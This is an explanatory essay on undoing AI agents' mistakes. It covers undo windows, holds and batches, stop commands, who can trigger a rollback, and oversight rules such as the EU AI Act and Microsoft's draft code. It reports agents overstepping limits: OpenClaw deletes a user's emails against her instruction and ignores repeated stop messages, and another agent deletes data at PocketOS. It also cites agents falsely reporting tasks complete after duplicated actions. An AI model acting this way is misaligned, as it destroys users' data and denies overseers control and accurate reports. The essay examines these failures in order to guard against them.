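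Retrying an action is safe only if doing it twice causes no harm. In Li's tests, automatic retries by the surrounding software cut the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once from 72% to 50%. RAC also retries before it compensates. If a refund succeeds but the reply is lost, RAC could issue a second refund while its log shows only one success. A later rollback would recover only one of the two payments.

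When an agent repeats an action by mistake, its report is unlikely to reveal the error. In 90% of the runs where this happened, the agent reported that the task was complete.

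## Noticing errors while they can still be undone

A saved copy or a compensating action helps only if someone uses it before the undo window closes. If *W* is the length of that window, measured from the agent's action, rollback can help only when:

time to notice + time to decide + time to undo < *W*

The time to notice runs from the action until a person or program detects that something is wrong. The time to decide includes finding the cause and reaching someone with the authority to respond.

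Suppose the subscription agent handles a prepaid customer at 2 a.m. An employee spots the mistake at 9 a.m., spends an hour confirming it and half an hour correcting it, so the total delay is 8.5 hours. With some plausible deadlines, the four actions turn out differently:

| Action | What closes the window for a clean undo | Window | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the billing record | The next invoice goes out in three days | 72 hours | Yes |
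| Issue the refund | The payment provider sends the money at 6 a.m. | 4 hours | No |
| Change access rights | The customer starts work at 8 a.m. without the features | 6 hours | No |
| Send the email | The email arrives at once | None | No |

The company also has a second, longer window to recover the excess refund, because it can add the amount to the next bill as long as the customer stays. But the fourth premise of the argument for designing limits, that people can undo the errors the limits miss, holds fully here only for the billing record. The company could have cancelled the refund and restored the features in minutes if somebody had noticed at 3 a.m.

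Undoing an action is often the quickest part of recovering from an error. At PocketOS, the recovery took 30 minutes, but the founder needed two days to reach someone who could carry it out. Waghmare and Sufi allow each tool's record to include an undo window, the period in which its actions can be reversed. A company could use this period to work out how soon someone has to check each kind of action.

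Nobody knows exactly when an error will surface or when it will become impossible to undo. Wang and colleagues illustrate this problem with a simple model. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, while a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing irreversibly and a chance *r* of recovering. About 10% of runs get through 100 steps without irreversible failure if *r* is zero, and about 60% do if *r* is 25%. The model implies that the agent eventually recovers from a share *r*/(*r* + 0.05) of errors, which is 83% when *r* is 25% but only half when *r* is 5%. These rates are invented, but they show how much the outcome of a run can depend on noticing errors quickly.

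### How errors come to light

The same researchers traced 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems, mostly working on question-answering tasks. For each run, Claude filled in a form with 38 fields, including where the error began, what evidence contradicted it and who flagged it. In the 88 runs from the larger of their two collections, the median gap between the original error and the visible failure was 67% of the run, which would be more than five hours in an eight-hour job.

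Agents, tools or automatic checks flagged a problem in 29 of the 95 runs. The agent that had made the error or the agent coordinating the work flagged it in 17 of these, a tool or automatic check in nine, and another agent in three. Agents responded in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan. None of these responses fully removed the error, and only four removed part of it. Typically, an agent noticed that it was repeating itself and changed its next action, but kept the false belief that had caused the loop.

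For each run, Claude also judged which controls could have caught the error, and which one was the most direct:

| Control | Could have caught the error | Most direct control |
|---|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads the evidence the agent ignored | 70 runs | 11 runs |
| Requirements and limits fixed at the start | 64 | 17 |
| Checking the agent's beliefs against the actual state of files or services | 41 | 17 |
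| Rules for ending a stalled run | 38 | 14 |
| Recording the source of every stored fact | 36 | 20 |
| Human review | 31 | 0 |
| Checkpoints | 1 | 0 |

Checkpoints probably come last because saving a state does not detect errors. Even if somebody had noticed the error, restoring the agent's own state to just before it would have been enough in only 35 runs. In another 56, the error came from the plan, the instructions or a stopping rule, so the agent would have repeated it.

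These are judgements about what would have worked, since nobody reran the agents with the controls in place. People had labelled the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs, and the starting point Claude identified was within one step of that label in 52. The study also provides little evidence about undo windows in real services, because in 92 runs the agents changed nothing in a shared or outside system.

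### Why people miss errors they look for

Wang and colleagues also cite the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, in which 36 programmers confidently missed many hidden defects in an agent's code. Their instructions had warned them that the automatic checks they had to pass covered only basic functionality, and they generally did look further. What they looked at was often unhelpful, as the 71 tasks with a hidden defect show:

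| Stage | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Did more than run the required checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed two more defects in other ways. In 23 tasks, they made only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work.

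In one task that closely resembles the subscription job, the agent wrote code that totaled a customer's charges but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example did not necessarily reveal the error, but a test with one charge and an equal refund did, because the balance should have been zero. Participants fixed this defect 75% of the time, compared with 8% for the hardest defect, so the overall rate depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

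Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they did not. The share of defects fixed rose with programming skill, from 17% for beginners to 57% for advanced programmers, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants' confidence barely fell in the second half of the study, after they had seen their earlier results.

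The researchers also interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One described scrolling through YouTube while Codex worked, and another rarely examined what an agent was doing unless something failed. Dhanorkar and colleagues likewise found that professional developers did little live monitoring. People who work this way notice a silent error only once it causes a visible problem, and by then it may be too late to undo.

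### Holding actions back

Delaying an action's effects, as Gray's databases do, also lengthens the undo window. If the company holds the subscription job's emails from 2 a.m. until noon, the window grows from zero to ten hours, and an employee who finds the mistake at 9 a.m. can still cancel them.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, describe software that applies a hold to a whole task:

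1. The agent changes files in a temporary copy, and the software puts outgoing actions such as messages in an "effect outbox".
2. The software records which results led to which later actions.
3. At the end, it checks the pending changes and messages together against the user's request, the agent's permissions and the company's policies.
4. If they pass, the software applies the changes and releases the messages. If they fail, it discards the changes and blocks the messages.

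An agent investigating an outage might read a log that contains a secret key, summarise the log and draft a message to colleagues. Each step looks reasonable, but the message may reveal the key. Before anyone receives the message, Cordon can trace it back to the log.

In 45 test workflows with risky combinations of steps, Cordon stopped every violation before it took effect, while versions of existing defences stopped 14. Chen and colleagues also report that tasks ran about a quarter faster with Cordon than without it, but this figure excludes time spent waiting for approval, which can be a major drawback of a hold.

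Holding an action gives people time to undo an error, but somebody still has to find it. The 30 wrong refunds would pass a check for leaked secrets and forbidden recipients. Holding actions also delays the 170 correct refunds, and it does not work when the agent needs the result of the action to continue, such as a confirmation number from a booking.

### Releasing work in small batches

The company can process a few customers and check them before continuing, instead of holding everything. A random first batch of ten has an 81% chance of containing at least one of the 30 mishandled customers, the same as the earlier spot check. The batch would contain 1.5 of them on average, so stopping there would spare the other 28.5. A batch of 18 would raise the chance of containing at least one to 95%.

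With a batch of ten, the chance of catching the problem falls to about 55% if the reviewer recognises each wrong customer independently half of the time. Assuming independence is optimistic, because all 30 cases contain the same mistake and a reviewer who does not know the rule for prepaid customers will accept all of them. If half of reviewers know the rule and always apply it, and the rest never notice the mistake, the chance is about 41%.

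The company can do better by choosing a batch of five customers who prepaid and five who did not. The error is then certain to appear, and comparing the two groups may make it easier to recognise. This works because the customer list already shows who prepaid. A mistake that affects only two customers for an unexpected reason would appear in a random batch of ten about 10% of the time.

Working in batches limits how many customers receive a wrong email, but emails already sent to the first batch cannot be recalled. Holding the emails before they go out would protect those first ten customers as well.

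### Checking results and stopping automatically

In the subscription job, each of the 120 wrong calls looks valid by itself, but the result is easier to judge. After each batch, a short program could check that every prepaid customer still has the old features and that each refund matches the amount the policy allows. If either check fails, the program stops the job and holds the remaining emails. The checks take only seconds, so the time to notice an error falls from hours to the length of one batch.

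Someone has to write the expected result independently of the agent, because an agent that writes its own test may build in the same misreading of the rule. Wang and colleagues note that a checker with the same information as the agent adds little. In the subscription job, an employee who knows the policy could work out the correct result for one customer of each type and have the program compare the agent's work with those examples.

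Automatic stops can also cause confusion. A content filter cut off the coordinating agent in 26 of 58 runs in one collection that Wang and colleagues examined. In 25 of those 26 runs, the surrounding software then produced a final answer that no agent had written. A company therefore needs its software to report a stopped job as unfinished and list the customer records it has already changed.

### Telling an agent to stop

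A stop command prevents further actions but does not undo earlier ones, which is what rollback is for. If an employee stops the subscription job after 100 customers, the agent will not change the other 100 subscriptions, but its changes to the first 100 will remain.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, an AI safety director at Meta, asked the agent OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete. She told it "don't action until I tell you to", but it began clearing her inbox. Willison (2026) reproduces her account and describes her screenshots. At 6:00 p.m. she asked what was going on. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", while the agent kept issuing commands. She then ran to the computer it was running on. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an incident record with an AI-generated summary,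 reports the loss of hundreds of emails.

Yue says her real inbox was so large that the software condensed the agent's history and lost her instruction in the process. The same workflow had worked on a small test inbox for weeks. *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that she called it a "rookie mistake". The test inbox never triggered the condensing step, so her success with it was weak evidence that the instruction would survive.

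The stop command failed for a different reason. PC Gamer quotes a reply to Yue saying that the single word "stop" would have aborted the current task, and that she might have had to repeat it for each task in the queue. Her longer messages apparently did not work as stop commands. Release notes from OpenClaw (2026) show that the developers soon added "stop openclaw" and the exact phrase "do not do that", and allowed punctuation at the end. The message must still contain only a stop phrase. This prevents a sentence like "don't stop until you finish" from ending a job, but it can also prevent a full sentence written in panic from stopping the agent.

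PC Gamer says the incident may never have happened, and the published accounts all rely on Yue's own posts. But the change to OpenClaw suggests that its developers took the problem seriously. Yue noticed the error and decided what to do within minutes, so a stop button that worked from her phone would have helped more than faster detection.

A dependable stop acts on the harness, the software around the model, which then refuses to run any more tool calls, including queued calls and calls from subagents. The company can also revoke the agent's credentials. Both measures work whether or not the model understands an instruction to stop. A request that has already been sent may still take effect, so someone has to check the outside services afterwards.

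In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents respond to new messages during a task. They used 165 web tasks, such as shopping and managing a site, and six models from 2025 or earlier. About 60% of the way through each task, a simulated user added a requirement, corrected a mistake or withdrew a condition. When the user added a requirement, the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, completed 55% of the tasks and the weakest 23%. Most successes came within ten further actions.

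The study had no comparison runs in which agents received the complete request from the start, so it is unclear how many failures the interruption caused. None of the messages told the agent to stop or undo anything. The results do show that an agent can receive a correction and still fail the task, which is a good reason to stop a job through the harness before explaining what went wrong.

### Who should trigger a rollback

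Pausing an agent requires less certainty than rolling back its work, because a false alarm does much less harm when it leads to a pause. Suppose an alarm is right with probability *p*. Responding prevents a loss *B* if the alarm is right and causes a loss *C* if it is wrong. The company should respond when *p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently when *p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*).

| Response | Loss prevented if the alarm is right | Cost if it is wrong | Respond when *p* is above |
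|---|---|---|---|
| Pause the job | $3,000 | $50 | 1.6% |
| Roll back the finished work | $3,000 | $2,000 | 40% |

Even a good alarm may justify a pause but not a rollback. Suppose the job goes wrong on one night in 100, and the alarm sounds on 90% of bad nights and 5% of good ones. Only about 15% of alarms are then correct, which falls between these thresholds. A pause gives someone time to investigate, but the undo windows of completed actions keep running.

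Checks that are too broad can cause false alarms. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes software that blocks an agent's action if a record has changed since the agent read it, whether the change is a harmless audit note or a failed safety test. In the subscription job, a new phone number would needlessly block a refund, so the software should check only the facts that the refund depends on, such as whether the customer has prepaid.

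It makes sense to let many people and programs, including the agent itself, pause a job, but to let far fewer roll one back. Someone who knows the refund policy can see that only 30 of the 200 customers need a correction. An automatic rollback of all 200 would take back correct refunds, and it could erase changes that customers or staff had made since. Automatic rollback is safer in an isolated copy that nobody else is using, or where a condition stops it from overwriting later changes.

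The person who decides also needs to know what the rollback will do. *Task-State Governance (2026)* describes a preview dialog that shows which steps the software would restore and which effects it cannot automatically compensate for. For the subscription job, such a preview could list the 30 billing records the company can restore and the 30 emails it can only follow with a correction.

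## Who is responsible for rules, approvals and recovery

A rollback preview helps only if it reaches someone with the authority to act on it. The phrase "human in the loop" can refer to three different jobs, so it does not make clear who that person is. A rule owner sets the limits within which the agent works. An approver decides whether a particular action can go ahead. A recovery owner is in charge of stopping the agent and undoing what it did. A company may have an approver for every refund but nobody who can cancel one overnight.

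### What each role needs

| Role | Authority | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule owner | To set the agent's permissions, spending caps and approval points | The company's policy, what each tool can do, and past errors | Days before the job, including time to test the limits |
| Approver | To refuse or correct an action, or pause the job | The exact action, the current state of its target and the consequences | Minutes per request, and few enough requests to read each one |
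| Recovery owner | To stop the agent, revoke its credentials, restore data, pay for compensation and contact customers | A log that the agent cannot alter, a list of snapshots, and the undo window of each action | A response within the shortest undo window, including at night |

In the subscription job, the rule owner could be the manager in charge of billing policy. She knows that customers who prepaid keep their features until the year ends, so she can cap refunds and write out the correct result for one customer of each type. Engineers would turn her rules into settings. Users in Yan's study mostly chose "ask" when they could have settled a rule in advance, which is a reason to assign this work to someone.

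The approver could be a senior member of the customer service team. On the afternoon before the run, he answers one question about how the agent will treat the 30 prepaid customers. The question includes an example showing the refund, the features and the email. If he does not answer, the agent leaves those 30 customers until morning.

The recovery owner could be an operations manager on call overnight. Under the deadlines assumed earlier, the payment provider sends the refunds at 6 a.m. and customers start missing their features at 8 a.m. She therefore needs permission to cancel refunds without waking the finance director, and a contact at the payment provider who answers at night. PocketOS lacked such a contact.

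Companies often make their security team responsible for recovery. Kavitha Mariappan, an executive at the data recovery company Rubrik, told SC Media that this is a mistake because agents also affect finance, legal work and customer service. She wants companies to set up rollback procedures before they deploy an agent. In Rubrik's survey, nearly nine in ten IT and security leaders wanted to be able to reverse an agent's actions without restoring entire systems. Rubrik sells recovery products, and the survey measures demand for an undo function, not its benefits. But Mariappan's point about responsibility applies to the subscription job, where someone has to decide which refunds were correct and what to tell customers, and a security team has no special knowledge of either.

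One person can hold all three roles, as a developer using a coding agent on a personal project usually does. That developer also bears most of the damage if something goes wrong. In a company, combining the roles creates a conflict of interest, since an approver who is tired of prompts can loosen the rules that trigger them.

### Why responsibility might follow design

People usually hold someone responsible for a failure only to the extent that the person could have foreseen and prevented it. Designers decide what the agent can reach, what an approval prompt shows, how many prompts each approver gets and whether anyone can undo the result. An approver who sees only "issue_refund(4417, 86.00)" cannot know that customer 4417 prepaid. By this argument, the prompt's designers should answer for the wrong refund, even though the approver clicked "yes".

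In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the most informative prompt led to less than half as many unsafe approvals as the barest one, which supports the factual part of the argument. A company that used the barest prompt and blamed its approvers for every mistake would be blaming them partly for its own choice of prompt.

The argument does not excuse every approver, because the person best placed to prevent the error depends on what went wrong:

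| What went wrong | Who could most easily have prevented it |
|---|---|
| The prompt showed only a customer number and an amount | The people who designed the prompt |
| The prompt showed that a prepaid customer would lose features that night, and the approver accepted it | The approver |
| The approver saw the same warning as the 600th prompt of the day | The manager who set the workload |
| An employee noticed the error at 3 a.m., but nobody on duty could cancel refunds | The executive who allowed the job to run without a recovery owner |
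| The payment provider ignored a valid cancellation request | The payment provider |

"Design" is also rarely the work of one company. At PocketOS, the customer had left a powerful token in a file, Railway had made such tokens the easiest kind to create, Cursor supplied the software around the model, and Anthropic trained the model. Each could have prevented the deletion. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants in a workshop held by NIST, the US standards agency, stressed the need for clear responsibilities across vendors and partners. If companies don't divide these responsibilities in a contract beforehand, each can blame another's design after an accident.

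### Blame and lost skills

Even if designers should answer for what they control, people may blame the operators instead. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares some human operators to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. These operators have little control over an automated system but take the blame when it fails, which protects the reputation of the system and its makers. One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators got much of the blame, although a light on the control panel had led them to think an open valve was closed.

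Elish chose her cases because they illustrate the pattern, so they can't show how common it is, but they do give a company reason to expect it. The decision log that AWS recommends is useful in an investigation, but it also records the approver's name against each of the 30 wrong refunds. A fairer log would also keep a copy of what the prompt showed and how many other requests were waiting. Moving responsibility to the rule owner can just create a new scapegoat, for example if the vendor's software failed to enforce a refund cap she had set.

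The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about industrial plants and aircraft, that designers automate what they can and leave the rest to operators. Operators have to take over when something unusual has already happened, but their skills fade without use, and someone who has only been watching may not know the current state of the process well enough to act. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because people step in so rarely.

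If the limits on the subscription agent work well, the recovery owner may direct only one real rollback a year, using tools that have changed since the last one. A script can restore 30 billing records, but she still has to decide which records are wrong, whether customers have acted on the emails and whether to stop the rest of the job. Better limits make these decisions rarer but no easier, so the people who design the limits also have to make sure that she can do her job.

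### Who has to justify the arrangement

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) surveys 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and finds two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot perform the oversight the policies expect of them. Second, the policies make it easier to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms, because the presence of a person reassures the public and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for harm the algorithms cause.

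Dhanorkar and colleagues argue that governance frameworks for AI agents assume oversight is feasible without specifying what it looks like in practice, and that users often have to do the overseeing.

Green proposes putting the burden of proof on the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for the decision in question and present evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

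Green was writing about government decisions, such as risk assessments in criminal courts, where the people affected usually cannot go elsewhere. A subscription company has no electorate to consult, but it can adopt the first half of the proposal. Managers would have to show that approvers catch wrong refunds before counting approval as a safeguard. Without that evidence, they would need to change the design or keep the agent away from refunds.

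Designed limits also need to be tested, because an untested refund cap or written rollback plan can falsely reassure a board of directors just as an approver can.

One objection is that this standard could block useful systems while leaving worse manual work in place. Employees changing 200 accounts by hand would also sometimes misapply the rule for prepaid customers. The company should therefore compare the agent and its safeguards with the process they would replace, including how far an error spreads. An employee who misreads the rule may mishandle a few customers before a colleague notices, while an agent that misreads it would mishandle all 30 overnight.

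### Rehearsals, planted errors and reviewed rules

Rehearsing rollbacks is one way to address the problem Bainbridge raised. The company could copy the billing system, introduce errors into some test accounts and ask the recovery owner to repair them at night with her actual permissions. The rehearsal should include an account that a customer has changed since the error and a compensating action that fails. The company could then compare the total time with the shortest undo window, which is four hours for the refunds. A first rehearsal will probably reveal simple problems, such as an expired password or a vendor contact who has left.

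Rehearsals provide less statistical assurance than they seem to. If ten independent rehearsals all succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). Rehearsals also cover only the faults somebody thought to include, as Bainbridge pointed out about simulators.

Planted errors test the approver in the same way. The company occasionally inserts a request it knows is wrong and ensures that approving it has no effect, as Anthropic did when it changed only the text of a prompt. The results estimate *d*, the share of wrong actions that a reviewer catches.

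Reliably estimating the share of errors that reviewers catch requires many planted errors. If a reviewer catches five of ten, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 81%. If they catch 50 of 100, the range narrows to about 40% to 60%. Five approvers who each receive one planted error a week would together need 20 weeks to reach 100. Planted errors may also be easier to recognise than real ones, because people plant only the mistakes they anticipate. For example, they won't plant a misreading of the rule for prepaid customers if they don't suspect the agent will make that mistake.

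The company's response to a low score matters as much as the score. If it disciplines the approver, it creates the crumple zone that Elish describes. If most approvers miss the same planted error, the prompt or the workload is the more likely cause, and the designers should change it.

Rules need protection because users tend to loosen the ones that get in their way. The company can let anyone on duty tighten a rule immediately, since doing so by mistake usually causes only a delay. An employee who wants to loosen a rule would need a written reason, an expiry date and the agreement of a second person who does not benefit from fewer approval prompts. The agent's credentials should not allow it to change any rules.

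The second person can replay the proposed rule on last month's log and see which actions would no longer need approval. If the customer service team wants to raise the agent's limit for refunds without approval from $20 to $100, the replay would show that the wrong $86 refund to customer 4417 would have gone through without review. This reviewer can get tired too, but a few rule changes a month are easier to read closely than hundreds of prompts a night. A reviewer from the same team may still agree too readily, so outside auditors are useful where the potential losses are large.

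### What governments require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the main legal requirement for human oversight of AI. It applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether people can repay a loan. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, decide not to use it, "disregard, override or reverse" its output, and halt the system safely with a stop button or a similar procedure.

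The article therefore requires that people be able to stop the system. It requires prior approval in only one case, where at least two people must confirm a match made by a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it. The power to reverse an output is close to a right to undo, but reversing an output may not reverse its effects. For example, an employer may reverse an agent's rejection of an applicant after the applicant has already taken another job.

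Article 26 also requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This covers much of what an approver needs, but the law does not separately require organisations to make anyone responsible for recovery.

None of these duties applies yet. The EU postponed them through amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Most of the rules for high-risk systems would otherwise have started to apply six days later. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring and credit. The date is 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Even then, an agent that moves customers between ordinary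 subscription plans would probably not count as high-risk.

Singapore published voluntary guidance specifically for agents on 22 January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new Model AI Governance Framework for agentic AI* reports that it recommends human approval at significant checkpoints. The framework also covers ways to take a malfunctioning agent offline, and Mondaq's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework* notes that each agent should have an identity tied to a supervising agent or user. The reversibility of actions is one of the factors companies should consider when they assess risk, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). A company could decide that an action is irreversible and add an approval point without building any way to undo it. The framework also asks companies to define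 who is responsible for what, both internally and with outside vendors.

*Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* gives reversibility more prominence. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, released it on 1 May with the US National Security Agency (NSA) and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains", as quoted in Autokaam's *Five Eyes Guts Agentic Rollouts, Bleeds the Productivity Pitch*. This advice sets no standard for how much an organisation must be able to undo or how quickly.

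The US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA have since published more detailed advice in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which calls AI "super intelligence" to comply with an executive order of September 2026. Its ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though companies that deploy such agents may use them too. The agencies recommend ways to quickly block, contain or terminate an agent, drills for response and recovery, and independent auditors.

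Approval in these practices applies to whole runs, not single actions. Organisations should start or resume a run only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The only practice in the "Recover" stage is to check and strengthen containment before the agents resume, which helps prevent a second incident but does not reverse the effects of the first.

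It is also unclear whether the subscription error would count as an incident under this document. The agencies define an incident as significant "uninstructed" actions that break limits set by the operator. They give unauthorized financial transactions as an example, but the subscription company had told the agent to issue refunds, and the agent misread how large they should be. NIST is considering separate guidance on malfunctions that cause harm, which might suit this case better.

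On 27 October, NIST staff and a co-author also published ten principles for giving agents their own identities. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* explains that each agent should be traceable to whoever launched it, its access should be temporary and revocable, and people should become more involved as the stakes rise. These principles support approval and provide a way to stop an agent, which can do nothing more once its access is revoked. Separate identities also help establish who was responsible, because when an agent shares an employee's credentials, it is hard to tell which of them acted. NIST acknowledges that current technology does not fully meet all ten principles.

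### Microsoft's position

Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own AI models on 14 September 2026. The draft requires the models never to resist correction or shutdown and to treat any violation of the code as a failure, according to Reuters' *Microsoft drafts AI code to keep all future systems under human control*. If a model cannot finish a task without breaking a rule, it should fail the task.

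The code also ranks the sources of a model's instructions. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026), Microsoft's code comes first, then the policies of the company operating the model, then the user's instructions. In the subscription job, an employee who launched the agent could not override the company's refund policy, and the company could not instruct the agent to resist a shutdown.

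InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026) describes a Microsoft test scenario in which the model has to stop a file transfer without reversing the completed part on its own initiative. This leaves the rollback decision to a person, who may know that some of the transferred files are already in use.

Microsoft has not yet trained any model on the code of conduct. ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* reports that the company plans to publish a revised version late in 2026 and use it to guide development from 2027. Even then, the code will not be a guardrail, because it will work by shaping the model's own behaviour.

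Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote in a post on 10 October that companies should assume a model is compromised, and that someone with the right authority must be able to halt it at any point in a task, as NDTV's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Calls For 'Emergency Brake' On Advanced AI* reports. He also wrote that the company using an agent should decide what the agent can access and when it needs approval, and enforce those decisions through controls the model cannot change, according to Business Standard's *Satya Nadella warns of AI insider risks, seeks stronger safety controls*. The Vanguard USA's *Nadella says AI models need an emergency brake* describes the post as his personal view, not company policy.

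According to Financial Express' *'Insider risks': Microsoft CEO demands kill switch mechanism for advanced AI models*, Nadella also wrote that companies cannot outsource responsibility for how AI acts on their behalf, whatever assurances the model's provider gives. This fits the argument from design to the extent that the company using the agent chooses its permissions and approval points. But Microsoft supplies AI models to other companies, so it benefits from a principle that places responsibility on the customer. Customers can reasonably accept responsibility only for what they can see and control.

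His proposals partly meet that condition, since they include tamper-proof records that people can read, independent audits and disclosure of serious failures. Approval is weakest when someone approves an action they should have refused. The emergency brake covers that case, but only if the authorized person notices in time. It cannot reverse the refunds that have already gone out, and the published accounts of his principles do not mention rollback.

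On 17 November, Microsoft (2026) announced that it would work with more than 40 organisations, including Adobe, KPMG and Mastercard, on open standards for recording what models and agents do. It said that companies often cannot reconstruct what happened between a request and its outcome. After the subscription job, such a record could show whether the agent misread the rule for prepaid customers or the rule owner never included it.
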